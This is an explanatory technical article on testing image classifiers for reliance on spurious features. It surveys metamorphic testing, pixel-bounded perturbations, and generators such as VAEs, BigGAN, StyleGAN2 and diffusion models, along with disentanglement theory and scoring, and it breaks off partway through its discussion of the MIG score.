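# Testing neural networks for untested feature invariances with disentangled latent representations

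## Why ordinary tests leave feature invariances unchecked

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "castle" or "palace". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules by hand. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network's labels match those that people gave to a large set of pictures. The learned rule may differ from the one the developers had in mind. Testing for feature invariances checks whether the network's answer changes when something that should not affect it changes. The methods that follow use a second neural network, which has learned how pictures of the relevant kind vary and can produce new ones.

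A classifier can learn to tell castles from palaces by the sky if the castles in its training pictures stood under cloud and the palaces in clear weather. Test pictures from the same collection share this correlation, so the classifier scores well on them. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately trained a network to have this fault. To confirm it, they needed two held-out sets of photographs, one with the same correlation as the training data and one with the correlation reversed. Developers ordinarily have only the first set, and they would have no reason to put together the second unless they already suspected that the classifier relied on the sky.

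Similar faults appear without anyone planting them. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) point out in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that a network may tell cows from camels by grass and sand. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds over land and 1,057 waterbirds over water, but only 184 landbirds over water and 56 waterbirds over land. A standard network reached 93.6% accuracy over all the test images and 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations. When it was trained without the 240 exceptions, these figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles both images and text, was not trained on the dataset and was told to ignore the background. It got 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst combination. Some of that gap may come from birds that are harder to recognise,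 but researchers could measure it only because the makers of Waterbirds had recorded the background of every picture.

When the training and test sets share a correlation, a model that relies on it more heavily can score higher. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned each class one setting and varied how often its pictures received it. As that frequency increased, accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed by the same scheme and fell on the original test pictures. People can barely see such compression traces, so inspecting the images would have done little to reveal the problem. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) cites cases in which classifiers kept a high accuracy after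 experimenters had removed the object from the pictures, as long as the test set had the same biases as the training set.

### What an invariance is

A feature is a property that varies between inputs and that a person could in principle describe, such as the position of a dog, the colour of a wall, or the presence of glasses on a face. The network under test is the trained model that the tester is examining. Feature invariance means that its output stays the same when a given feature changes but the correct answer does not. Whether the correct answer changes depends on the task. Adding glasses to a face doesn't change it for a network that decides whether the face is smiling, but does for a network that detects glasses.

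Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, put this in symbols. Write x ~φ x′ for two inputs that differ only in the feature φ. The feature is irrelevant to the task if label(x) = label(x′) for every such pair. It is spurious if it is irrelevant and there is nonetheless at least one pair for which

|Fₜ(x′) − Fₜ(x)| > τ,

where Fₜ is the network's raw score for the class t and τ is a threshold that the tester picks. One pair is enough to prove a dependence. A thousand pairs without a large change prove nothing about the next one.

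Photographs serve this purpose badly because the definition requires pairs that differ in only one feature. A collection of photographs rarely contains the same castle from the same spot in two kinds of weather, so somebody has to make the second picture and know its correct label.

### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and an expected result. Software testers call the source of the expected result an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Some programs have a simple one. For example, a tester can check a sorting program by seeing whether the items in its output are in order. A classifier has no such simple oracle, because an oracle for "is this a castle?" would have to recognise castles. Dunn and colleagues use O for the function that assigns every input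 its correct label. They point out that the network is an approximation of O, and that a developer who already had O would not have trained the network.

People can act as the oracle, and Barr and colleagues treat them as the last resort when no automatic check will do. But Terragni (2026), writing about language models in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that rare and subtle failures may take millions of test inputs to find, far more than anyone can pay people to label.

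In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing as a way around this. The tester checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should when the input changes in a known way, which doesn't require knowing the correct output. For example, Terragni notes that a number and its negative must have the same square, so a tester can run a squaring program on both and compare the results. A feature invariance is also this kind of relation between inputs and outputs.

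To test a classifier, the tester starts with a seed, an input whose correct label is known, and alters it in a way that should not change the label. The seed's label then serves as the expected label for the altered input. Dunn and colleagues describe the alteration with a function t(x, p), which changes the seed x by an amount p, and a similarity constraint d(p), which holds only if the change preserves the correct label, written O(t(x, p)) = O(x). If d(p) holds and the network's top label for t(x, p) differs from the seed's label, the test has failed and the network is at fault.

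The results then depend on d. A loose constraint allows changes that alter the right answer, so the tester counts correct outputs as errors. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, including GPT-4, and found violations in 18% of cases on average. When they examined 937 violations by hand, about 62% were real errors. In the rest, a rewording had changed the meaning, or two different outputs were both acceptable. A tight constraint avoids these false alarms but keeps the tests close to the labelled examples. Testers of image classifiers have mostly chosen tight constraints, of two types.

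### Changes too small to matter

The more common type limits how far the pixels may move. To a computer, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A change to the picture is another list of the same length, δ. There are two usual ways to measure its size. The ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance: square every entry, add them up and take the root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Dunn and colleagues give these limits as typical for ImageNet:

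‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) ≤ 3

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ 16/255

Screens commonly show 256 levels of each colour, so the second limit lets every number in the picture move by up to 16 levels. The first limits the total change across the picture. Turning three black pixels white uses up that limit, as does moving every number by about two levels. Other limits are also in use, such as an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the small pictures of the CIFAR dataset, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

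The tester searches for the change within the limit that most increases the network's error. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. In practice, a search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it may miss a change that produces a wrong label.

A network that fails these tests has a real fault, but the tests check only one invariance, that the output should not change when no pixel changes much. If a dog in a photograph is moved from one side of a lawn to the other, the correct label is still "dog". If the dog covers a tenth of the picture and its new position doesn't overlap the old one, about 10,000 pixels switch between fur and grass. If their colour values change by 0.3 on average, the ℓ₂ distance between the two pictures is about 52, some seventeen times the limit, and the largest single change is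 at least 76 levels where 16 are allowed, so no test under either limit can include this pair.

Raising the limit does not help. Dunn and colleagues cite pixel changes of ℓ₂ size 22 that turn a picture into one of a different class. Moving the dog across the lawn produces a change more than twice as large, so a limit high enough to allow it also allows changes that alter the correct label. The pixel distance between two pictures is a poor guide to whether they share a label, unless that distance is tiny.

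A tester can infer very little from a good pixel-robustness score about whether a network ignores an irrelevant feature such as the sky. The usual way to harden a network against small pixel changes is adversarial training, which trains it on the worst permitted changes, and this can either increase or reduce its reliance on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarial training under the ℓ₂ norm, or under the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), increased this reliance, because an attacker limited to a fixed total change has to spread it more thinly when the network draws on more features, including irrelevant ones. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions in a simplified setting with linear classifiers, where ℓ∞ changes reduced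 the reliance on a spurious feature when its correlation with the label was only moderate.

The newest evidence, from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The study used four networks made robust to ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and generated 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the networks labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures aimed at it, each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

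The 50% is less damning than it looks, because the two networks always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched any given answer and the average had to be 50%. The design did not force all four networks to score 50%, however. One that saw as people do could have scored around 86%, with its rivals scoring lower. The cleaner comparison uses 17 other hardened networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, and the more robust networks among the 17 did no better than the rest. These figures are not everyday error rates, because the pictures were selected to cause disagreement. Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training that constrains a network's answers only very close to natural pictures.

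### Changes somebody thought of

The other type of constraint allows large, visible changes, but only from a fixed list. Programmers write functions that rotate, shift, dim or blur the picture, cover part of it with a black square, or add artificial fog. Each function is designed to preserve the label, though this only holds within limits, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

Such tests take few resources to run and do find faults, but they change every picture in the same way, whatever it shows. For example, they add fog to a picture of a wolf just as they would to one of a coffee mug. Dunn and colleagues observe that no function of this sort could turn the snow behind an animal into grass or make a dog put its tongue out, because the program would have to find the snow or the dog.

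The list also covers only what its author thought to include. ImageNet-C, long the standard test of this kind, applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) showed that the web pictures used to train many models already contain most of these distortions, so a good score no longer means much. It introduced six stranger distortions, designed by hand, including mosaics, stickers and a checkerboard of light and dark. Each is applied at five strengths, for more than 130,000 test pictures in all. Models that had scored similarly on the older tests scored differently on the new ones. The benchmark is useful, but it only extends the list, and none of its tests concern skies.

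Hand-made changes can take account of an image's content with the right tools. Roder and Schweighofer trained a small network to separate foreground from background, using 287 hand-marked pictures for Waterbirds, and then pasted birds onto new backgrounds. They did this to improve training, but the same method would also produce test pairs. It works well on backgrounds, but someone first had to suspect that the background affected the network's predictions.

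### Learning the features from data

The alternative is to get the list of changes from the data. A generator is a model trained to turn a short list of numbers into an input such as a picture. The space of all such lists is its latent space, and the hope is that moving through it changes the picture in the ways real pictures differ.

A simple example is the toy dataset *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017). It contains 737,280 pictures of a single white shape on a black background, covering every combination of three shapes (square, ellipse, heart), six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, and there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ways to colour that many pixels black or white, nearly all of which look like static. Yet five numbers are enough to identify any picture in the set. Many researchers suppose that natural data has a similar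 structure, with real pictures filling only a low-dimensional surface within the space of possible ones. This idea is known as the manifold hypothesis.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, trained a variational autoencoder on these shapes. It consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses a picture into a few numbers (six here) and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. Training also pushes the numbers towards a standard bell curve, so that numbers drawn at random from that curve should decode into sensible pictures. After training, the decoder can serve as a generator.

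They then took an ellipse in the middle of the frame as the seed and changed one of its six numbers at a time. One number moved the ellipse sideways, another moved it up and down, a third changed its size, a fourth rotated it, and a fifth changed it into a different shape. The sixth had no visible effect because the autoencoder had no sixth feature to store. The networks had been given no information about position, size or rotation.

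If the network under test classifies shapes, changing any of four of these numbers tests an invariance, because an ellipse remains an ellipse wherever it moves. Changing the fifth does not, because it changes the correct answer. The resulting image changes are far beyond any pixel limit. Moving a 200-pixel ellipse clear of its old position changes only one number in the latent space, but it flips 400 pixels completely, giving an ℓ₂ distance of 20 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the largest possible.

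This works only if each latent direction (a coordinate, channel or line in the latent space along which a tester moves) changes one feature and leaves the others alone. Disentanglement is the degree to which latent directions do this, and researchers have several ways to measure it. Any unwanted change in other features is leakage. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, a 2024 paper, gives an example with handwritten digits. Moving along the direction for rotation, starting from a 5, produced some 0s and 6s. A tester who believed that only the rotation had changed would mark the answer "6" as a failure, even though the network had read the digit correctly.

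The method looks better on the shapes than it would on photographs. Matthey and colleagues built the shapes from independent features and included every combination exactly once. Nobody has a full list of features for photographs, and Dola and colleagues note that there is no accurate way even to count the features in a latent space. A generator also learns only the variation in its training pictures. If every castle in them is under a cloudy sky, the generator may be unable to draw one in sunshine. Testers can therefore check the effect of the sky without having thought of it beforehand, but only if the sky varies in the training data.

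With a generator in hand, a basic test goes as follows:

1. Train or obtain a generator for the kind of input that the network under test handles.
2. Find a latent direction and check that it changes one feature, with little leakage into others.
3. Choose a seed that the network under test labels correctly.
4. Move along the latent direction and generate the changed input.
5. Check that a person could still label the new input with confidence, and that the label is still the seed's.
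6. Run the network under test on both inputs. If the feature is irrelevant to the task and the output changes substantially, the invariance has failed.

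## Choosing a generator and where to change its features

Testers of image classifiers have used three families of generator: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. They differ in what a tester can change and in how long they take to generate an image. Diffusion models generate complicated scenes best, but they are the slowest and the hardest to control through their latent space.

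### Variational autoencoders

The autoencoder trained on dSprites had six latent coordinates. An encoder of this kind does not assign a picture x one exact value per coordinate. It outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws the value at random as z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard bell curve. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

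The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns the original picture a high probability, averaged over the random draws. In the second, q(z|x) stands for the encoder's bell curves for this picture and p(z) for the standard one, with mean 0 and spread 1. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are. For a single coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A coordinate with those values for every picture carries no information. To carry some, its mean has to vary between pictures or its spread has to shrink. Either change raises the KL term, so the term penalizes carrying information, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

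An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, proposed raising it, on the hypothesis that if some features vary independently, the most efficient code gives each its own coordinate. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, offered a fuller explanation. The codes are noisy, so the decoder will sometimes confuse neighbouring codes, which does least harm if they represent similar images. Some features also matter more to the reconstruction than others and need more precision. The encoder sets precision separately for each coordinate, so it can give features different precision only by putting them on different coordinates.

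In a test on pictures of a blurry spot that moved around a black background, an autoencoder with β = 1 spread the two features, horizontal and vertical position, over four coordinates. In places, a small change in a coordinate made the spot jump or produced two spots. With β = 150, the autoencoder used two coordinates, and the spot moved smoothly as each one changed.

The cost is detail. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into two parts:

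E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over all the pictures. Penalising the last part makes the coordinates more independent, which is what a tester wants. But a higher β also penalises I(x; z), the amount of information the code holds about the picture.

A tester can lose whole features this way. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true features of the dSprites shapes and gradually raised the amount of information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), its pictures showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Features that contribute little to pixel accuracy appear last. If β is too high, an autoencoder for faces might leave out earrings, so tests that use it couldn't vary them.

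There is no formula for the right β. Higgins and colleagues used 250 for photographs of celebrities, 20 for computer-drawn faces and 5 for chairs, and recommend choosing β with a disentanglement score or by eye. Even at 250, one coordinate changed age and sex together, turning an elderly man into a younger woman. Burgess and colleagues suggested raising the information limit during training instead. According to *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024), such hand-set schedules are hard to control and finding the best β is impractical.

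### BigGAN and its early layers

A GAN also consists of two networks, but they are trained against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label. BigGAN, a conditional GAN for ImageNet, takes random numbers z and a label such as "castle" and generates a picture of a castle. New random numbers produce a different castle, so a tester can generate as many new seeds as needed, each with a requested label.

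Dunn and colleagues changed the activations inside BigGAN, the large sets of numbers that each of its 18 layers passes to the next. They adjusted only the first six layers, because earlier layers tend to determine which objects appear and how they look overall, while later ones affect materials, edges and colours. The search starts with all adjustments at zero and changes them step by step, in the direction that most favours a chosen wrong label, until the network under test gives that label. The total size of the adjustments has to stay small, but the change in the pixels is not limited, so a dog can move from one side of a lawn to the other. A test took 0.8 minutes on average.

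This search suits a tester who has no particular feature in mind. It is less suited to a controlled test of one feature, because it alters many activations at once and someone has to compare the two pictures to see what changed.

### StyleGAN and its style channels

StyleGAN gives much narrower controls. In the original design, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced, the random numbers z never enter the drawing layers directly. A mapping network of eight layers first turns the 512 numbers of z into another 512, called w. The drawing layers start from the same learned block of numbers every time, and w affects them only through "styles". At each layer, a learned function turns w into a scale s and an offset b for every channel, a channel being one grid of activations:

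new x = s · (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + b.

Each layer resets each channel's mean and standard deviation before applying its own style, so a style acts on one layer and is then replaced by the next layer's style. This keeps the effects of different styles separate.

The purpose of adding w is to make it easier to change one feature without changing others, which testers need to do. Random draws of z have to reproduce the frequencies in the training data. If the data contain no long-haired men, no region of z should produce one, so the space has to bend around the gap, and a straight path towards longer hair may also change the person's sex. The space of w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bend. Classifiers pick up spurious features where combinations like this are missing, so testers want to generate them. But the generator wasn't trained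 on these combinations, so its images of them need checking.

Karras and colleagues copied styles from one face to another to show what each group of layers controls. The coarse layers (4 by 4 and 8 by 8 pixels) carried over pose, face shape, general hair style and glasses. The middle layers (16 by 16 and 32 by 32) changed smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The fine layers (64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024) mainly changed the colour scheme and the finest texture. Separate noise inputs determine where individual hairs and freckles appear. A tester should keep this noise the same for the seed and the altered picture, or the hairs will move too.

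The later version, StyleGAN2, has one style number per channel. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) counted 9,088 of them in a model that generates 1,024-pixel faces, the same number as in the generator that Chen and colleagues used for testing. Of these, 3,040 control the conversion to colour and change colours without altering shapes. The other 6,048 affect the picture's content, and 1,871 of those consistently affected one region, such as the hair or the clothes. The style channels scored 0.75 out of 1 for disentanglement, compared with 0.54 for w and 0.31 for z. However, the number of local channels depends heavily on the subject. A bedroom model had only 421 out of 5,376 channels.

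StyleGAN has one more setting that testers use, truncation, which pulls w towards its average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

A lower ψ usually gives cleaner but less varied pictures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured this on tests close to the border between two classes. For handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 tests without truncation and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, while the average visual difference between accepted tests fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17. These are small samples, and acceptance did not rise steadily as ψ fell. Truncation also moves pictures away from unusual ones, which matters when testing for a rare feature.

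### Diffusion models

Training a diffusion model means adding noise to pictures in many small steps and teaching a network to remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, save computation by doing this in the compressed space of an autoencoder, whose decoder turns the result into pixels.

One way to change the picture a diffusion model generates is to alter its starting noise, which consists of 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched for failures this way in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. *LatentGandr* (2026) notes that diffusion models lack the clear directions for features such as age or expression that people have found in GANs, so a tester should not expect to find a coordinate in the noise that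 controls a feature such as the sky.

The text prompt is the other main control. It names the class, as BigGAN's label does, and can also name a feature to change. Raising a setting called the guidance scale makes the pictures follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 when making seeds and 1.4 when altering them.

A tester can also intervene inside the diffusion model. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, which attaches a trainable copy of part of the model to the original and keeps the original's parameters fixed. For each test, HyNeA adjusts the copy until the network under test gives a chosen wrong answer, while penalizing differences from the first image. Like the search in BigGAN, it looks for failures rather than varying a feature the tester picked.

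### What the generators cost

Maryam and colleagues ran all three families on the same graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090. For three of their datasets they report:

| Pictures | Generator | Latent numbers | Training time | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Autoencoder | 400 | 6 minutes | 0.27 ms |
| | GAN | 100 | 9 minutes | 0.7 ms |
| | Diffusion | 16,384 | 6.8 hours | 961 ms |
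| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 1,024 | 7.1 hours | 2.5 ms |
| | GAN | 100 | 7.5 hours | 1.7 ms |
| | Diffusion | 16,384 | 6.0 hours | 1,903 ms |
| ImageNet | Autoencoder | 512 | 42 hours | 12 ms |
| | GAN (BigGAN) | 128 | 15 days | 21 ms |
| | Diffusion | 16,384 | 30 minutes | 1,946 ms |

The training times for diffusion are not comparable with the rest because they cover only the fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, not its expensive original training. For ImageNet, they cover fine-tuning only on single classes, teddy bears and pizzas.

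Two seconds per picture hardly matters to a tester who wants a few hundred pairs, but it matters a great deal in a search. The benchmark allowed each search up to 250 rounds of 25 pictures, or 6,250 in total. At the ImageNet speeds, generating that many would take about two minutes with BigGAN and 3.4 hours with Stable Diffusion.

Diffusion is still far slower per picture than StyleGAN, but newer methods compensate by generating fewer pictures. Weissl and colleagues measured the time per finished test, including the search. On ImageNet, HyNeA averaged 64 to 98 seconds, depending on the network under test. Mimicry, an existing method that searches StyleGAN's latent space, took 109 to 121 seconds, and GIFTbench, which searches the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, took 190 to 213. HyNeA needed only about 17 to 25 pictures per test, while Mimicry needed about 2,500. In one of these comparisons,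 that works out to 3.7 seconds per picture for HyNeA, including the time to calculate its adjustments, and 0.04 seconds for Mimicry.

On faces, Mimicry took 52 seconds and HyNeA took 221. This apparent reversal of the order mostly reflects failed searches, because Mimicry changed the network's answer in only 1% of those cases and nearly always used up its budget.

Testers can also quickly rank StyleGAN's channels by their influence on the network under test. Chen and colleagues ranked all 9,088 in under six seconds when they could calculate gradients through the network, and in about 140 seconds when they could only run it and read its output.

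### Starting from a real picture

A tester who starts from a generated seed knows its latent code exactly but must rely on the generator for its label, whereas one who starts from a real photograph knows the label but has to recover the latent code.

An autoencoder's encoder computes a real picture's latent code in one step, but the picture rebuilt from that code may be a poor copy. Maryam and colleagues made their autoencoder seeds by encoding and decoding real test pictures, then counted how many the classifier still labelled correctly. The counts were 99 of 100 for handwritten digits, 39 for CIFAR-10, 25 for pizzas and 14 for teddy bears. The CIFAR-10 classifier's listed accuracy was 86%, so most of the loss on CIFAR-10 must come from the reconstruction. When BigGAN generated new seeds instead, the classifier labelled 99 pizzas and 85 teddy bears correctly.

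StyleGAN has no encoder, so one way to recover a photograph's code is to start from a guess and adjust it until the generated picture matches. Wu and colleagues did this in three spaces: w, a larger space with a separate w for each layer, and the style channels. The style channels gave the closest match and w the loosest, but edits looked most natural in w and least natural in the style channels. When the search can adjust so many numbers, it can match a photograph with a code unlike any the generator normally receives, and changing such a code produces artefacts.

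They compromised by training an encoder to predict the style channels and then refining its prediction with 50 steps of adjustment, instead of the few thousand a full search takes. This removed most of the encoder's errors and allowed clean edits, at least on faces. The diffusion testers described above avoid the problem by starting from random noise.

Whatever the method, the tester should compare the network's output on the altered image with its output on the unaltered reconstruction. Comparing it with the output on the original photograph would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of errors in the reconstruction.

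### What the generator has seen

The generator can be trained on the same data as the network under test, as Maryam and colleagues did to keep their comparison fair. But it then learns the same correlations from that data, and may be unable to generate the sunny castle that would expose the fault.

Chen and colleagues instead took StyleGAN2 models that others had trained on large collections of faces, dogs and cars, and fine-tuned them on a few thousand pictures from each task. They argue that a generator trained from scratch on the network's own data usually learns a poorer range of features, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. However, broader data can yield pictures that the network was never meant to handle. Fine-tuning reduces that risk, but too much of it would presumably bring the correlations back.

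Any generator may also leave out part of its training data. GANs are known for this, while diffusion models are less prone to it. Dunn and colleagues found a likely case when they tested a network they had trained to tell oranges from lemons by the presence of leaves. Of the tests that started from oranges, 69% revealed the fault, many by removing the leaves, compared with only 11% of those that started from lemons. The network had the same fault in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that BigGAN seldom generates lemons with leaves. Someone who had started only from lemons could easily have concluded that leaves hardly mattered to the network.

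Testers can look for such gaps before they begin. Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and ran 40 classifiers over them, one for each attribute, such as grey hair or lipstick. Only 31 of the attributes appeared in between 5% and 95% of the faces. Very few faces had a necktie, for example. This check only finds gaps in features that have a classifier, but a tester who ran it would know not to rely on that generator for neckties.

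The table below matches the generators to what a tester may need.

| Testing need | Generator | What to change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pictures, starting from real labelled examples | Autoencoder, with β above 1 if features mix | One latent coordinate | Loses detail, and sometimes whole features |
| Many fresh seeds from varied classes, with no feature chosen in advance | Conditional GAN such as BigGAN | Activations of early layers | Several features may change at once |
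| One narrow feature at a time, on a single subject such as faces or cars | StyleGAN2 | One style channel | Needs a model for that subject; real photographs are hard to recover |
| Complicated scenes, or a feature that the tester can name | Diffusion model | The prompt for a named feature, the starting noise for general variation | Slow, and the noise has no clear directions for features |

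## Checking whether one latent direction changes only one feature

A style channel labelled "eyebrows" may also fade the frames of a person's glasses. Suppose that a glasses detector ignores eyebrows and that its score falls by 4 points when the glasses disappear. If the channel thickens the eyebrows and fades the frames by a quarter, the score might fall by about 1 point, and a tester who doesn't notice the fading will wrongly report that the detector relies on eyebrows. Chen and colleagues, whose tool Detect tests classifiers through StyleGAN2's style channels, note a similar overlap in which changing the glasses can slightly alter the shape of the eyebrows.

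Leakage can also cause a false alarm, as with the rotated 5 that turned into a 6, or hide a fault. If thick eyebrows raise the smile detector's score by 1 point, the fading glasses frames cancel the rise and the detector passes. Leakage does less harm when every feature that changes is irrelevant to the task. A smile detector that changes its answer when eyebrows and glasses change together has a real fault, although the tester cannot tell which of the two caused it.

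### Why unlabelled pictures cannot settle the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method trained on unlabelled data alone can guarantee that each feature gets its own latent coordinate. Testers therefore still need to check models trained this way for leakage.

Two features are enough to see why. Take pictures of a spot that differ only in the spot's horizontal position and its brightness. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they vary independently, each along a standard bell curve. An ideal generator g has one coordinate for each, z₁ for position and z₂ for brightness. The probability density of a pair of values is

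p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. A rotation leaves all such distances unchanged, so it leaves the distribution unchanged too. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ also follow standard normal distributions and are independent of each other. A second generator can take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and pass the result to g. If both generators receive random inputs from these distributions, they produce the same images with the same frequencies.

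A spot of average position and brightness has the code (0, 0) in both generators. In the first, raising z₁ by 1 moves the spot one standard deviation to the right and changes nothing else. In the second, raising u₁ by 1 moves it 0.71 standard deviations to the right and also brightens it by 0.71 standard deviations. If the network under test is sensitive to brightness, a tester using the second generator could easily mistake that for sensitivity to position.

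A training method that uses only the pictures cannot distinguish between the two generators. Whatever axes it finds, another set of features, each depending on several of those axes, would explain the pictures equally well. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers any number of independent continuous features above one, and the features need not be normally distributed. For other distributions, one can convert each coordinate to a normal distribution by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. Formally, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged while ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j, so every new coordinate depends on every old one.

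Statisticians have long known a simpler version of the problem, in which the data are a linear mixture of features. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, point out that independent component analysis can undo this mixing, but only if at most one feature has a normal distribution. Pictures are not linear mixtures of their features, and no comparable general result exists for the nonlinear case.

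The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because a training method may happen to favour the right axes. In Burgess and colleagues' explanation of the β-VAE, for example, training favours the unrotated axes if position needs more precision than brightness, but not if both need the same precision.

### How often training finds them anyway

Locatello and colleagues also measured how well such preferences work. They trained 12,600 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE, on seven datasets of simple pictures such as dSprites, with 50 random starts at each of six penalty strengths. On average, the choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and variant and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random start accounted for the rest, and a good one often let a model with a bad setting score higher than a model with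 a better setting.

They found no reliable way to recognise the runs that disentangled well without using labels. Reconstruction error and the KL term showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Copying the best settings from one dataset to another barely helped. A model with the copied settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the settings came from the same dataset. In most variants, a stronger penalty made the noisy codes that the encoder draws during training less correlated, but it made the average codes, which people usually use to represent pictures, more correlated.

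These percentages come from small autoencoders and mostly artificial pictures, so they may not carry over to a StyleGAN trained on faces. Still, a tester who trains an autoencoder should train several with different random seeds, score them on labelled pictures and keep the best.

A tester can also use labels to repair a generator with the wrong axes. If a few pictures of the spot are labeled with its true position, the tester can work out that position equals (u₁ − u₂)/√2. The tester can then move diagonally in latent space, raising u₁ by 0.71 and lowering u₂ by 0.71, to shift the spot by one standard deviation without changing its brightness.

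Pairs of pictures can replace the labels. Two pictures of equally bright spots in different places differ in one coordinate of the unrotated code and in both coordinates of the rotated one, so comparing them shows which code is right. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses Ada-GVAE, a training method based on this idea. It compares the two pictures' codes coordinate by coordinate, treats the coordinates that differ most as changed, and averages the others so that both pictures share them, so nobody has to label which feature changed. Neighbouring frames of a video of a robot arm could supply such pairs, since little changes from one frame to the next, but a collection of unrelated photographs contains none.

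### Scores for disentanglement

Researchers have proposed several scores for how well latent coordinates match features. The common ones require knowing the true features of many pictures, so most published scores come from artificial datasets.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG. The mutual information I(zⱼ; vₖ) is the amount by which knowing the coordinate zⱼ reduces the uncertainty about the feature vₖ. The total uncertainty about the feature is its entropy, H(vₖ). For each of the K features, take the coordinate with the most information about it, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the entropy. The MIG is the average:

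MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best coordinate; vₖ) − I(runner-up; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

The score runs from 0 to 1. The rotated spot generator gets 0 because u₁ and u₂ are equally informative about position and equally informative about brightness.

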